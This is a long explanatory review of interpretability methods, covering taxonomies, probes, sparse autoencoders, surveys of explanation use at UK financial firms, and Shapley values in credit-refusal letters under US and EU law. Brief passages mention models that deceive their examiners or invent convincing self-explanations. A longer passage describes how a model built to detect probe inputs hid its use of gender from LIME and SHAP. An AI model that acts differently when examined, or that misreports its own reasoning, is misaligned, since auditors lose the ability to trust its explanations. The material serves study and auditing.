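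The families further along this list are not always better. Behavioural tests are fast and need few resources, while mechanistic analysis takes a lot of computing and researchers' time. Barez and colleagues reserve mechanistic analysis for questions that less demanding methods can't answer, such as whether a model has intentions that don't show in its outputs, or whether it lacks some dangerous capability. Behavioural tests can't answer the second question because they can confirm only that a capability is present.

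Their coverage does not follow the two criteria closely. They devote a long section to training data attribution, which traces an output back to the examples the model learned from, although they say it meets neither criterion. They include it because researchers increasingly use mechanistic analysis to suggest where a behaviour came from and then search the training data to check. They also cover purely descriptive methods in depth because these give researchers something to intervene on. Their later formal definition of mechanistic interpretability requires examining internal computations but does not mention intervention. The criteria are therefore best understood as a standard for judging claims, since the same method can meet them in one experiment and fail them in another.

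### Six research orientations

Barez and colleagues also sort the people who use these methods. They describe six orientations, or research programmes with shared goals and assumptions, and rate each one:

| Orientation | Goal | Typical tools | Expected time to impact | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety interventions without full understanding | Steering, probes, behavioural tests | Short | High |
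| Ambitious | A complete causal account of the model | Circuit discovery, increasingly strict tests | Long | Low |
| Developmental | An explanation of how abilities form in training | Mathematical theories of learning | Long | Low |
| Across time | Predicting and controlling what training will produce | Tracking a model through training | Medium | Medium |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Training models to report on themselves | Medium | High |
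| Automated | Analysis at a scale people cannot manage | Sparse autoencoders, language-model agents | Short | Medium |

The ratings are expert judgements, and some of them probably can't be measured yet. But the orientations help explain why researchers who use the same tools disagree about what counts as progress.

The main disagreement is between the pragmatic and ambitious programmes. Pragmatic researchers choose tasks that they can test on current models and that resemble problems they expect in more powerful ones. They use any method that works, including a plain prompt. Ambitious researchers reply that partial understanding can't rule out a failure in the part nobody has examined. The objection is fair, but it does not make a complete account easier to achieve, and the ambitious programme's results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. Barez and colleagues rate the ambitious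 programme highest for robustness to a model that tries to deceive its examiners, and lowest, along with the developmental programme, for scalability.

Developmental researchers study training to explain how a mechanism forms, often by identifying abrupt changes in what a network has learned. Researchers who work across time also study training, but they want to predict a bad outcome early enough to prevent it, for example by changing the training data.

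Introspective methods are practical because anyone can ask a model to explain itself in an ordinary chat. They rest on the hypothesis that a model has access to information about itself that outsiders struggle to recover. But a model may invent a convincing explanation, so Barez and colleagues want independent tests of what it reports. For example, if a model says a certain feature drove its answer, disabling that feature should change the answer.

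In a typical automated pipeline, one language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description, such as "code that opens files". A second model uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new passages. The closer its predictions are to the real activations, the better the description scores. People still need to check a sample, because a model with a blind spot will repeat the same mistake across every feature it describes.

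A method can serve several orientations. For example, a probe that flags an undesirable trait during training is useful both to pragmatic researchers and to those who work across time. A company's use of probes is therefore weak evidence of what it hopes to learn from them.

### Six methods under the different schemes

The table below classifies six methods by the general axes and the two main specialist schemes. For methods that Räuker and colleagues do not discuss, it gives the cell of their scheme whose description fits best.

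| Method | General axes | Räuker and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for inputs | Post hoc, local, often model-agnostic | Out of scope; they cover Shapley values only for neurons | Input attribution, treated briefly |
| Heatmaps | Post hoc, local, mostly model-specific | Out of scope | Input attribution, treated briefly |
| Concept bottleneck models | Intrinsic, with the same concepts for every input | Representations, intrinsic | Concept-based, treated briefly |
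| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Post hoc, model-specific, both local and global | Not discussed; closest to representations, post hoc | Mechanistic, treated in depth |
| Linear probes | Post hoc, model-specific, one direction for all inputs | Representations, post hoc | Concept-based; mechanistic after a causal test |
| Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) | Post hoc, local, model-specific | Not discussed; closest to representations, post hoc | Named among mechanistic methods, with no section of their own |

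The general axes distinguish these methods poorly. They give heatmaps and NLAs almost the same description, although a heatmap marks parts of an input and an NLA describes an internal activation in words. Räuker and colleagues' scheme separates those two but puts SAEs, probes and NLAs in the same cell. Barez and colleagues separate SAEs from probes, but their reasons are not entirely consistent.

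#### When a probe becomes mechanistic

A linear probe finds a direction in a layer's activations that goes with some property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. High accuracy shows that the information is there. But the model may never use it, in the way that an office may keep files nobody opens. To find out, researchers can remove the information and see whether anything changes, a technique called amnesic probing. If *h* is the activation and *w* is the probe's direction, they replace *h* with

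*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

This subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, suppose the activation has two numbers instead of thousands, with *h* = (3, 1) and *w* = (1, 1). Then *h* · *w* is 4 and ‖*w*‖² is 2, so we subtract 2 × (1, 1) and get (1, −1). The new activation has no component along *w*, so the probe can no longer separate positive from negative.

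The researchers then let the model continue from the edited activation. If it gets worse at a task that depends on sentiment, that suggests the removed information contributed to its performance. If nothing changes, the result is inconclusive, because the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. The removal can also be imperfect and damage other concepts, which could itself cause a drop in performance.

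Activation patching tests the same direction by adding information. Researchers take a positive sentence's activation and copy the part along the probe's direction into the model as it processes a negative sentence. If the output becomes more positive, the model uses the information the probe found. Adding either test makes the work mechanistic research by the standard of Barez and colleagues, even though the probe is the same.

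The causal test is not always worth running. Barez and colleagues accept an ordinary probe for a safety filter, which only has to recognise that something is wrong. They advise against concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent, since the probe may be too weak to find it.

#### Sparse autoencoders and concept bottlenecks

By the same standard, it is odd that SAEs count as mechanistic from the start. An SAE also produces directions in activation space, and researchers can train one without intervening on the model. Barez and colleagues themselves warn that many SAE features may play no causal role. Until someone tests an SAE feature by intervention, it supports no stronger causal claim than a probe does. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the two methods better by noting that an SAE, unlike a probe, can find a concept that nobody thought to look for.

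In the older scheme, SAEs fit best with concept vectors, a group of post hoc methods that match directions in activation space to concepts. Most of the work that Räuker and colleagues list in this group starts from a set of example images for each concept. But in one method they mention, researchers find the directions first and then look for their meaning, as with SAEs.

Concept bottleneck models make predictions through named concepts, so a user can change the value of a concept and see the prediction change. That looks like an intervention on the model's internals, and Barez and colleagues agree that such models could count as mechanistic, but they discuss them only briefly and separately from other models built to be interpretable. A bottleneck imposes concepts that people chose, whereas sparse training only simplifies the network's structure and lets it learn its own concepts. Räuker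 and colleagues also separate bottlenecks from sparse training, but because bottlenecks concern representations and sparse training concerns subnetworks.

#### Attention

Räuker and colleagues classify attention as both intrinsic and post hoc. A transformer calculates how strongly each token draws on the others as part of its normal operation, so researchers can inspect these attention weights without any added method. Interpreting the weights is still post hoc, and researchers have built interactive displays to help with it. Some designs are fully intrinsic. ConceptTransformer, for example, explains its outputs through attention to concepts that the user defines.

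Both surveys cite evidence that attention maps may not be faithful, which the double label does not reflect. Barez and colleagues note that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance. Like a probe, an attention map gives researchers a hypothesis that they need to test by intervening on the network.

#### Natural language autoencoders

NLAs appeared in 2026, more than three years after the older scheme. They belong with representations because they describe a layer's activation, and they are post hoc because they work on an already trained model. Self-explaining models also produce readable text, but they explain their own outputs, while an NLA is a separate pair of language models.

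Barez and colleagues list NLAs among the main mechanistic approaches, as a way of decoding activations into language, and cite them again as an example of automated interpretability. Their survey is inconsistent about the closely related activation verbalisers, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Its text excludes them from introspective interpretability because the explainer is technically a separate model, but its comparison table lists them as an introspective tool. The inconsistency is understandable, since researchers often create the explainer by training a copy of the model it explains.

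An NLA, much like a probe, does not by itself meet the causal criterion. If its second model can rebuild an activation from the text, the text kept much of the activation's information, but this does not show that the original model used that information to produce its answer. To show that, researchers would have to change what the description refers to and check whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

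### What each survey leaves out

Räuker and colleagues exclude input attribution and methods that treat the model as a black box, but say that this is not a judgement of their value. They chose inner methods partly because of current interest in them and partly because they suit certain goals, such as editing a network or finding knowledge that does not show in its outputs. They do include attribution when it scores internal neurons instead of inputs. Their survey therefore covers Shapley values for neurons, but not the Shapley values for inputs that a lender might use.

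Barez and colleagues call input attribution "scalable and widely used", but give it only a short section, where they warn that different methods can produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction. They also cover behavioural testing only briefly. They concentrate on transformers and list extending their methods to other designs as an open problem, so even less of their survey would apply to a hospital whose scanner software uses an older type of image network.

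These are reasonable limits for surveys of internals, but they can mislead newcomers about which methods are in use. A survey may spend hundreds of pages on methods with few users outside research and two paragraphs on one that a bank runs every day. The general surveys have the opposite gap. Schwalbe and Finzel describe heatmaps and other attribution methods in detail, but their search ended in early 2021, before researchers applied SAEs to large language models and well before anyone built an NLA.

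## What organisations report using

Researchers and regulators have used interviews and questionnaires to ask organisations which methods they use, and the answers since 2020 have mostly agreed. Organisations that explain their models usually score how much each input contributed to the output. The answers are less clear about how often those models are deep networks.

### Interviews with early users

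Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. They believed theirs was the first study of how organisations use explanation methods.

About twenty of the fifty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet explain their models. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells software for explaining and monitoring models, led these hour-long interviews. It asked about each team's models and workflow, what was going wrong, and whether explanations would help. Most of the data scientists struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and one whose model had 60 input features wondered whether five would do as well. Others wanted to know when incoming data had drifted from the training data, or needed reasons to give customers and internal auditors. People who are asked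 about their problems and then offered a remedy tend to say it would help, so these interviews are better evidence of the problems than of demand for any method.

The other interviews, with about thirty people at some twenty organisations, concerned actual use. The interviewers asked whether the organisation explained its models, with what type of explanation, for whom and in what context. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably keener on explanations than the average company. About half were academic or non-profit bodies, and some interviewees were professors describing their consulting work. Bhatt and colleagues list eight of the uses they heard about:

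| What the model did | Method | Who read the result | How the organisation judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers | Completeness |
| Assessed insurance risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts | Completeness |
| Flagged malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators | Completeness |
| Guided cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers | Sensitivity |
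| Detected smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers | Faithfulness |
| Labelled posts positive or negative | Feature attribution | Engineers | Size of change |
| Handled Medicare applications | Counterfactuals | Engineers | Size of change |
| Detected objects in uploaded images | Adversarial perturbation | Engineers | Size of change |

Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, were the most common form of feature attribution in the study. Engineers were the most common readers of explanations, and mainly used them to check a model before release. Other staff read them in three of the eight cases, but the person affected by the decision did not read them in any. No organisation reported deploying global methods, though some were studying them.

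The most detailed case is Organisation A, which helped financial institutions explain their credit models and worked mostly with tabular data. Before a model went live, risk analysts reviewed the Shapley values to see whether the model relied on the features a person would use. Decision-makers could then see each feature's share of a prediction as a percentage. If three features score 0.22, −0.12 and 0.06, their sizes add up to 0.40, so their shares are 55%, 30% and 15%, with a sign to show the direction. These percentages show which features mattered most but not how much they moved the prediction, since scores ten times as large would give the same shares. Organisation A hoped to show these explanations to applicants eventually.

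It had also tried LIME, but preferred Shapley values because LIME's explanations often went against human intuition. LIME's scores can also change with the random samples it draws, which is a separate reason to distrust it. But choosing a method by intuition is risky. If a model has learned something odd, a faithful explanation should look odd too, and an organisation that picks the method with the most sensible-looking explanations may never find out.

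Completeness, the most common test in the table, doesn't settle this either. It requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. Exact Shapley values always pass, whether or not they help a loan officer, so completeness falls short of the application-grounded tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim called for.

Organisation B, which analysed videos of drivers' faces, reported a clearer benefit, and it was using deep networks. Its engineers used heatmaps to check that the smile detector relied on the mouth. Heatmaps for a detector of raised cheeks showed that it also relied on the mouth, because people who smile tend to raise their cheeks. For drowsiness, the company kept deep networks for recognising closed eyes, yawns and other signs, and trained a simple model to combine their outputs so that the reasons for the final answer were easy to see. Its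 engineers never found a useful way to combine heatmaps across 100 million video frames, and the heatmaps were not shown to drivers.

Some of the uses hardly involve an explanation at all. The healthcare company looked for counterfactuals by solving a small optimisation problem:

choose *c* to minimise *d*(*x*, *c*), subject to *f*(*c*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the original input, *f* is the model and *d* measures distance, so *c* is the nearest input that gets a different answer. For an applicant, that could be advice on how to correct a form. The company's engineers also averaged these distances over many inputs to get a robustness score for comparing models. The company that moderated images solved nearly the same problem to find the smallest change that would get a banned picture accepted, and its engineers received the average over a set of test images. That average helps in choosing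 a model but doesn't explain any particular decision. Two of the study's authors had also helped invent the counterfactual method that the healthcare company adapted, so the method's inclusion in the table is weak evidence that counterfactuals had spread.

Over half of the organisations in the study named influence functions as their preferred tool for tracing an output to the training data. These functions estimate how much each training example affected an output. Only one organisation, an insurer, had deployed them. It wanted to show drivers how it had priced similar people, but the method kept returning outliers. A questionnaire that asked only whether organisations used influence functions might have counted anywhere from one user to more than ten, depending on how respondents interpreted "use".

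For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong and colleagues (2020) held 22 semi-structured interviews with people in industry about how they thought about interpretability while planning, building and using models. Much of what they heard was about colleagues in different roles working together and comparing their own understanding of a problem with the model's behaviour. These colleagues often aimed to build trust within the organisation as well as in the model. This fits Organisation A, where risk analysts reviewed what data scientists had built. A method can therefore be useful for starting a conversation between two departments even if nobody has measured its faithfulness. A count of methods in use does not distinguish this use from use as evidence about the model.

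### Surveys of UK financial firms

Interviews at twenty organisations can show how a method fits into someone's job, but the sample is too small to estimate how common the method is. The best figures come from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. The 118 respondents included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three-quarters were using AI, and 81% of those, or roughly 72 firms, used some explanation method. More than half used three or more. Feature importance was the most popular at 72%, followed by Shapley values at 64%. The report does not make clear whether those are shares of all AI users or only of the 81%. If the latter, they equal about 58% and 52% of AI users.

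Feature importance ranks first in both 2020 and 2024, but the term means different things in the two sources. Bhatt and colleagues use it for scores for a single prediction, including Shapley values. The regulators describe it as a general ranking of a model's features and list Shapley values separately. Such a ranking is closer to a global explanation, which nobody in the earlier study had deployed. Practice may have changed, or the earlier interviewers may not have counted the plain importance rankings that many tree-based models produce automatically.

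The percentages also count firms rather than models. The median large UK bank reported 39 uses of AI, and it would count as using Shapley values even if it applied them to only one credit model. The survey asked about model types in a separate question. Gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, made up 32% of all reported uses. Transformer-based models came second with 10%, and random forests and decision trees were close behind. Software can compute Shapley values especially quickly for tree-based models, so much of the 64% probably does not involve deep networks. The published figures cannot confirm this because they don't link methods to models.

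Even the figures on model types are hard to interpret. Foundation models, large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, accounted for 17% of uses and transformers for only 10%, although nearly all foundation models are transformers. Some firms may have put models they bought in a separate category for third-party or proprietary products, without knowing or recording what type they were.

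Firms widely used explanation methods, but of those using or planning to use AI, only 34% reported completely understanding it, while 46% reported only partial understanding. The regulators attributed this limited understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which made up a third of all uses.

The two regulators repeated the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Participation was voluntary, according to the notice quoted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026), and firms had until 31 July to respond. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, 105 of which completed the full survey. The share using AI was 86%, but the regulators cautioned against direct comparison with earlier years because the respondents and questions had changed. Firms with an AI team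 and results to report may also have been more willing to complete a long survey.

By 2026 generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. Banks may still be using the models to which they applied Shapley values, since a bank can add writing assistants without retiring any credit models. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that the share of systems firms rated as having high impact fell from 16% to about 7%, while the number of such systems rose. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems, so a few large companies can shift any percentage based on system counts. Even so, the 2024 figures on explanation methods describe a period when a typical system was much more likely to have named columns as its inputs.

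In the newer survey, Wraight reports, 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built, but only 24% claimed it for third-party systems, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts instead. Third parties supplied 39% of all systems and 53% of those with high impact. According to DIGIT, 94% of full-survey respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

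People from these firms can discuss how to explain a language model without meaning an interpretability method. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) cover a June meeting of a group whose members include staff from Lloyds, HSBC, JP Morgan and Amazon Web Services. One workshop, on explainability in generative AI, defined the goal as understanding decisions and whether a system behaves as intended. The case study, on quality assurance, used human review, adversarial testing and documentation that auditors can follow to meet this goal. The minutes mention no method that scores inputs or reads activations, but they are a short summary of personal views, so an attendee may well use one. Still, a firm that followed the workshop's approach could truthfully report that it addresses explainability for its language models without anyone having examined a model's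 internals. A survey question that leaves "explainability" undefined will therefore collect answers about different activities. This matters more for language models than for credit scoring, where practice has at least settled on a few methods.

### What the software supports

Software is a second source of evidence. A method is unlikely to spread if every user has to program it from a paper, and the contents of the main tools show which methods are easy to try:

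| Tool | What it offers | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Shapley values, with fast versions for tree models and approximations for deep networks | A model to query; the fast versions need the model itself |
| Captum | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, heatmaps, LIME, Shapley approximations, scores for layers and neurons, concept tests | A network written in PyTorch |
| InterpretML | Explainable boosting machines and other readable models, plus SHAP and LIME | Usually tabular data |
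| TransformerLens | Ways to record and edit a language model's activations | The weights of a supported model |
| Neuronpedia | A website for browsing sparse autoencoder features, with example texts and descriptions | Only a browser, but the site must host the model |

SHAP, Captum (from Meta) and InterpretML (from Microsoft) all include Shapley values. This matches the surveys, but organisations may have chosen Shapley values partly because the available software made them easy to use. Bhatt and colleagues found approximate Shapley methods simple to deploy, whereas the counterfactual tools of the time either worked only on certain types of model or needed access to the model's internals. One research scientist told them that a general-purpose method like SHAP was "likely overkill" for the older kinds of model that many financial institutions ran on tabular data.

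The large cloud companies made similar choices. Google's Vertex Explainable AI uses sampled Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and a heatmap method called XRAI. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify also uses an approximation of Shapley values. Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard trains a simpler model to imitate the original and derives feature importance from the simpler model. It also offers counterfactuals. A paid service is slightly better evidence of demand than a free library, since the provider has to maintain it, but a customer may pay for the platform without using its explanation tools.

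Withdrawals of tools are just as hard to interpret. In 2025 Microsoft deprecated the first version of its Azure machine learning toolkit, which included an explanation package called azureml-interpret. By then the dashboard offered the same kind of explanation, so the deprecation probably had more to do with reorganising the product than with a loss of interest.

Download counts measure only installations, though they look more objective than surveys or product lists. If a company's test server reinstalls SHAP every time a programmer changes some code, 50 changes a day over 250 working days add up to 12,500 downloads a year, possibly without anyone reading an explanation. Other packages can also install SHAP automatically. A bank that keeps its own copy of approved software, however, might download the library once for a hundred analysts. A steady rise over several years suggests that a library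 is still in use and that more projects depend on it, but it doesn't show whether the users are students or lenders, or whether they are explaining a decision tree or a transformer.

The tools for inner methods have different users. TransformerLens lets a researcher pause a language model partway through its computation, save and change the activations at any layer, and then let the model continue. Researchers can therefore use it for ablation and activation patching, the causal tests that Barez and colleagues require of mechanistic work. Neuronpedia lets visitors look up a feature without programming, read the passages that activate it most strongly and, for some models, amplify it to see how the output changes. Both count as public tools on this reference's scale, but they produce material for an investigation, whereas SHAP returns a ranked list that a loan officer can read straight away.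 Captum falls between the two because it can score individual neurons as well as inputs.

They also depend on access that many organisations lack. A bank that reaches a language model only through a supplier's online service can't load it into TransformerLens. Wraight reports that 34% of firms in the 2026 survey named limited transparency into third-party systems as a major constraint on adopting them. The companies that train the largest models have full access and can write their own tools, but that work wouldn't appear in a public download count or a survey of banks.

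## Shapley values in lending decisions

Lenders in the United States and the European Union often have to tell applicants why they were refused credit. When a model with dozens of inputs makes the decision, the lender needs to identify the few inputs that mattered most. Shapley values, the most common form of attribution in the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, are one way to do this.

### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

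Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. A member's Shapley value is the average change in earnings when that member joins, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. In a credit model, the inputs are the members and the prediction is the earnings.

Suppose a model estimates an applicant's probability of approval from income and debt. The estimate is 0.50 when neither is known, 0.60 with income alone, 0.30 with debt alone and 0.35 with both.

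| Order | Change when income joins | Change when debt joins |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Debt, then income | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.075 | −0.225 |

The two values add up to −0.15, which is exactly the gap between 0.50 and 0.35. The order matters because this applicant's income helps less once the model also knows about the debt, and averaging over the orders splits that joint effect evenly. For any number of inputs *n*, the value of input *i* is

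φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction when it is given only the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Most models cannot make a prediction with an input left blank, so *v*(*S*) needs a definition. An older technique, which *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) calls a brute-force method, trains a separate model for every group of inputs. With 20 inputs, that would take over a million models. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which explains the lender's existing model. In its usual form, SHAP fills in the missing inputs with values from other applicants and averages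 the resulting predictions.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that only one way of dividing a prediction into additive scores has a certain set of desirable properties. One is completeness, which is why the two scores above add up to the whole drop from the baseline of 0.50. Another is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's score must not fall. The division is unique only for a given *v*, which someone must still define.

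Twenty inputs still make over a million groups to evaluate for each applicant. Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, evaluates a sample of groups and fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which inputs are present. In this fit, a group of size *s* gets a weight proportional to 1 / [C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*)], where *n* is the number of inputs and C(*n*, *s*) is the number of groups of that size. With four inputs, a group of one or three has twice the weight of a group of two. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), Kernel SHAP assumes that the inputs are independent. Inputs in credit data seldom are, so the procedure can evaluate the model on applicants who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with a 25-year credit history.

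Other versions use the structure of a particular kind of model. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists LinearSHAP for linear models, TreeSHAP for trees and DeepSHAP for neural networks. TreeSHAP works through the trees' branches instead of sampling random groups, whereas DeepSHAP gives only approximate values.

### How the baseline and the method change the answer

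Shapley values explain a difference between two predictions, so they depend on what the lender compares the applicant with. Consider a simple scorecard that adds 2 points for every $1,000 of income and subtracts 3 for every percentage point of card utilisation, the share of the card limit in use. An applicant with an income of $28,000 and utilisation of 60% fails. In a model that only adds up its inputs, each Shapley value is just the difference in points on that input:

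| Comparison | Points lost on income | Points lost on utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| A typical approved applicant ($48,000, 50%) | 40 | 30 |
| An applicant just above the pass mark ($32,000, 45%) | 8 | 45 |

The main reason for the refusal is income under the first comparison and utilisation under the second, although the arithmetic is exact in both cases. Comparing with the average of all applicants would create a further problem, because a lender that accepts only the best tenth of applicants may refuse someone who is better than average, and that person's scores would add up to an advantage.

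LIME answers a different question. The simple model it fits to altered copies of an input only has to match the lender's model near the original. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) ]² + a penalty for complexity

where *f* is the lender's model, *z* is an altered copy and π(*z*) is larger for closer copies. Kernel SHAP fits almost the same regression but takes its weights from the Shapley formula. As *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out, LIME does not guarantee that its scores add up to the gap from the average prediction.

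LIME and Shapley values can give different scores without either being wrong. Say a model penalises debt up to $40,000 and ignores anything beyond that. For an applicant who owes $60,000, small changes in debt make no difference, so LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives debt a score near zero. A Shapley comparison with someone who owes $10,000 gives it a large negative score. The Shapley score is more useful for a refusal letter.

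### From a score to a letter

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair et al., 2022) describes how to use Shapley values to give reasons for a refusal. The model estimates the applicant's probability of default, *p*, and the lender refuses if it exceeds a threshold. The procedure converts *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and compares the applicant with a single approved reference profile, a version of the method called Baseline Shapley. It groups related inputs into factors that a person would understand, so that several measures of past borrowing become "credit history", and divides the difference in log-odds among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the refusal letter, usually through a list of standard reason codes.

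*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that lenders cannot in general add up TreeSHAP's scores for single inputs to get the score of a factor that groups them. Suppose a high card balance, a low card limit and a recent missed payment together add 6 points of risk, but only if all three are present. Scored separately, each input gets 2 points, so the balance and the limit total 4. If the lender treats those two as one factor, that factor and the missed payment get 3 points each. A high score for a "revolving credit" factor also does not show whether the lender should tell the applicant about a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation.

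Nair and colleagues worked at Wells Fargo, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that the bank later applied for a patent on the procedure. The application shows commercial interest, but it is not evidence that any Wells Fargo customer has received a letter written this way. The letters don't show which method was used, because a line such as "credit history too short" looks the same whether it came from SHAP or from a scorecard.

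### US law on refusal notices

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice that either gives the principal reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which Shanklin and colleagues analyse, says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use any particular method to select the reasons.

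The interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These rules were written with scorecards in mind, but the first method is close to a Shapley comparison with an applicant who only just passed.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in a 2022 circular that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. In 2025 it withdrew that circular and a related one from 2023, along with much of its other guidance, but the regulation and its official interpretation stayed in place. A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 amended Regulation B but did not change the duty to send notices. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the rule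 removes the "effects test" (under which a policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results), narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programmes.

A lender using a neural network therefore has the same duty as one using a scorecard, but less guidance on how to meet it. The notices may also matter more now. Congress wanted them to deter discrimination by making lenders state their reasons. Shanklin and colleagues note that this works mainly against direct discrimination, which Regulation B still prohibits.

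### EU law on automated credit decisions

The main EU precedent began when an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. A second court, responsible for enforcing that decision, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency had to tell her.

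On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

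The court also suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which Shapley values do not directly provide. In the example with income and debt, debt had a Shapley value of −0.225, but replacing only the debt with other applicants' figures would raise the estimate from 0.35 to 0.60, a change of 0.25. The applicant cannot work out from either number how much debt to pay off to get approved. A counterfactual explanation would give that amount, so a European lender that relies on SHAP alone might have to add one.

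The EU's new consumer credit directive gives consumers a further right from 20 November 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2023/2225*, 2023). If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation and a review of the decision (Mondaq, *Consumer Credit Directive II*).

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. The new credit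 directive may narrow it further, so Article 86 could add little for ordinary consumer loans. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked.

A refused applicant probably cannot rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, though a court could read the dates differently. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the rules classifying credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk start on 2 December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, published on EUR-Lex, a system already in use by that date generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, so an old credit model could stay outside it for years.

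### Tests of the explanations

Two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, but the lender's letter can include only one list. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often methods disagree. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. They also compared six attribution methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets, one about German loan applicants. Their measures included the proportion of top features that two methods shared and whether those features had the same order and sign. The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists had no principled way to choose between them, so many used a favourite method.

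Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a model's owner can also mislead these methods on purpose. Both methods query the model with artificial inputs, so they built a model that could detect such inputs. On loan data covering 1,000 people, it classified real applicants by gender alone but used a harmless feature when it detected an artificial input. Because most of the inputs from LIME and Kernel SHAP were artificial, their explanations often named the harmless feature and hid the role of gender. The attack worked better against LIME than against SHAP. It matters most for an outside auditor who can only query the model, since someone with the full code could find the detector. A dishonest lender might not need a detector, because it could choose a convenient baseline instead.

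Explanations can also change when a lender retrains a model that was not designed to mislead. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) tests this by training 100 credit card default models that differ only in their random starting point and ranking the features in each by SHAP value. It measures agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. This is a sensible check before a lender replaces a model, but even a score of 1 would not establish that the top-ranked features are the right reasons for a particular refusal.

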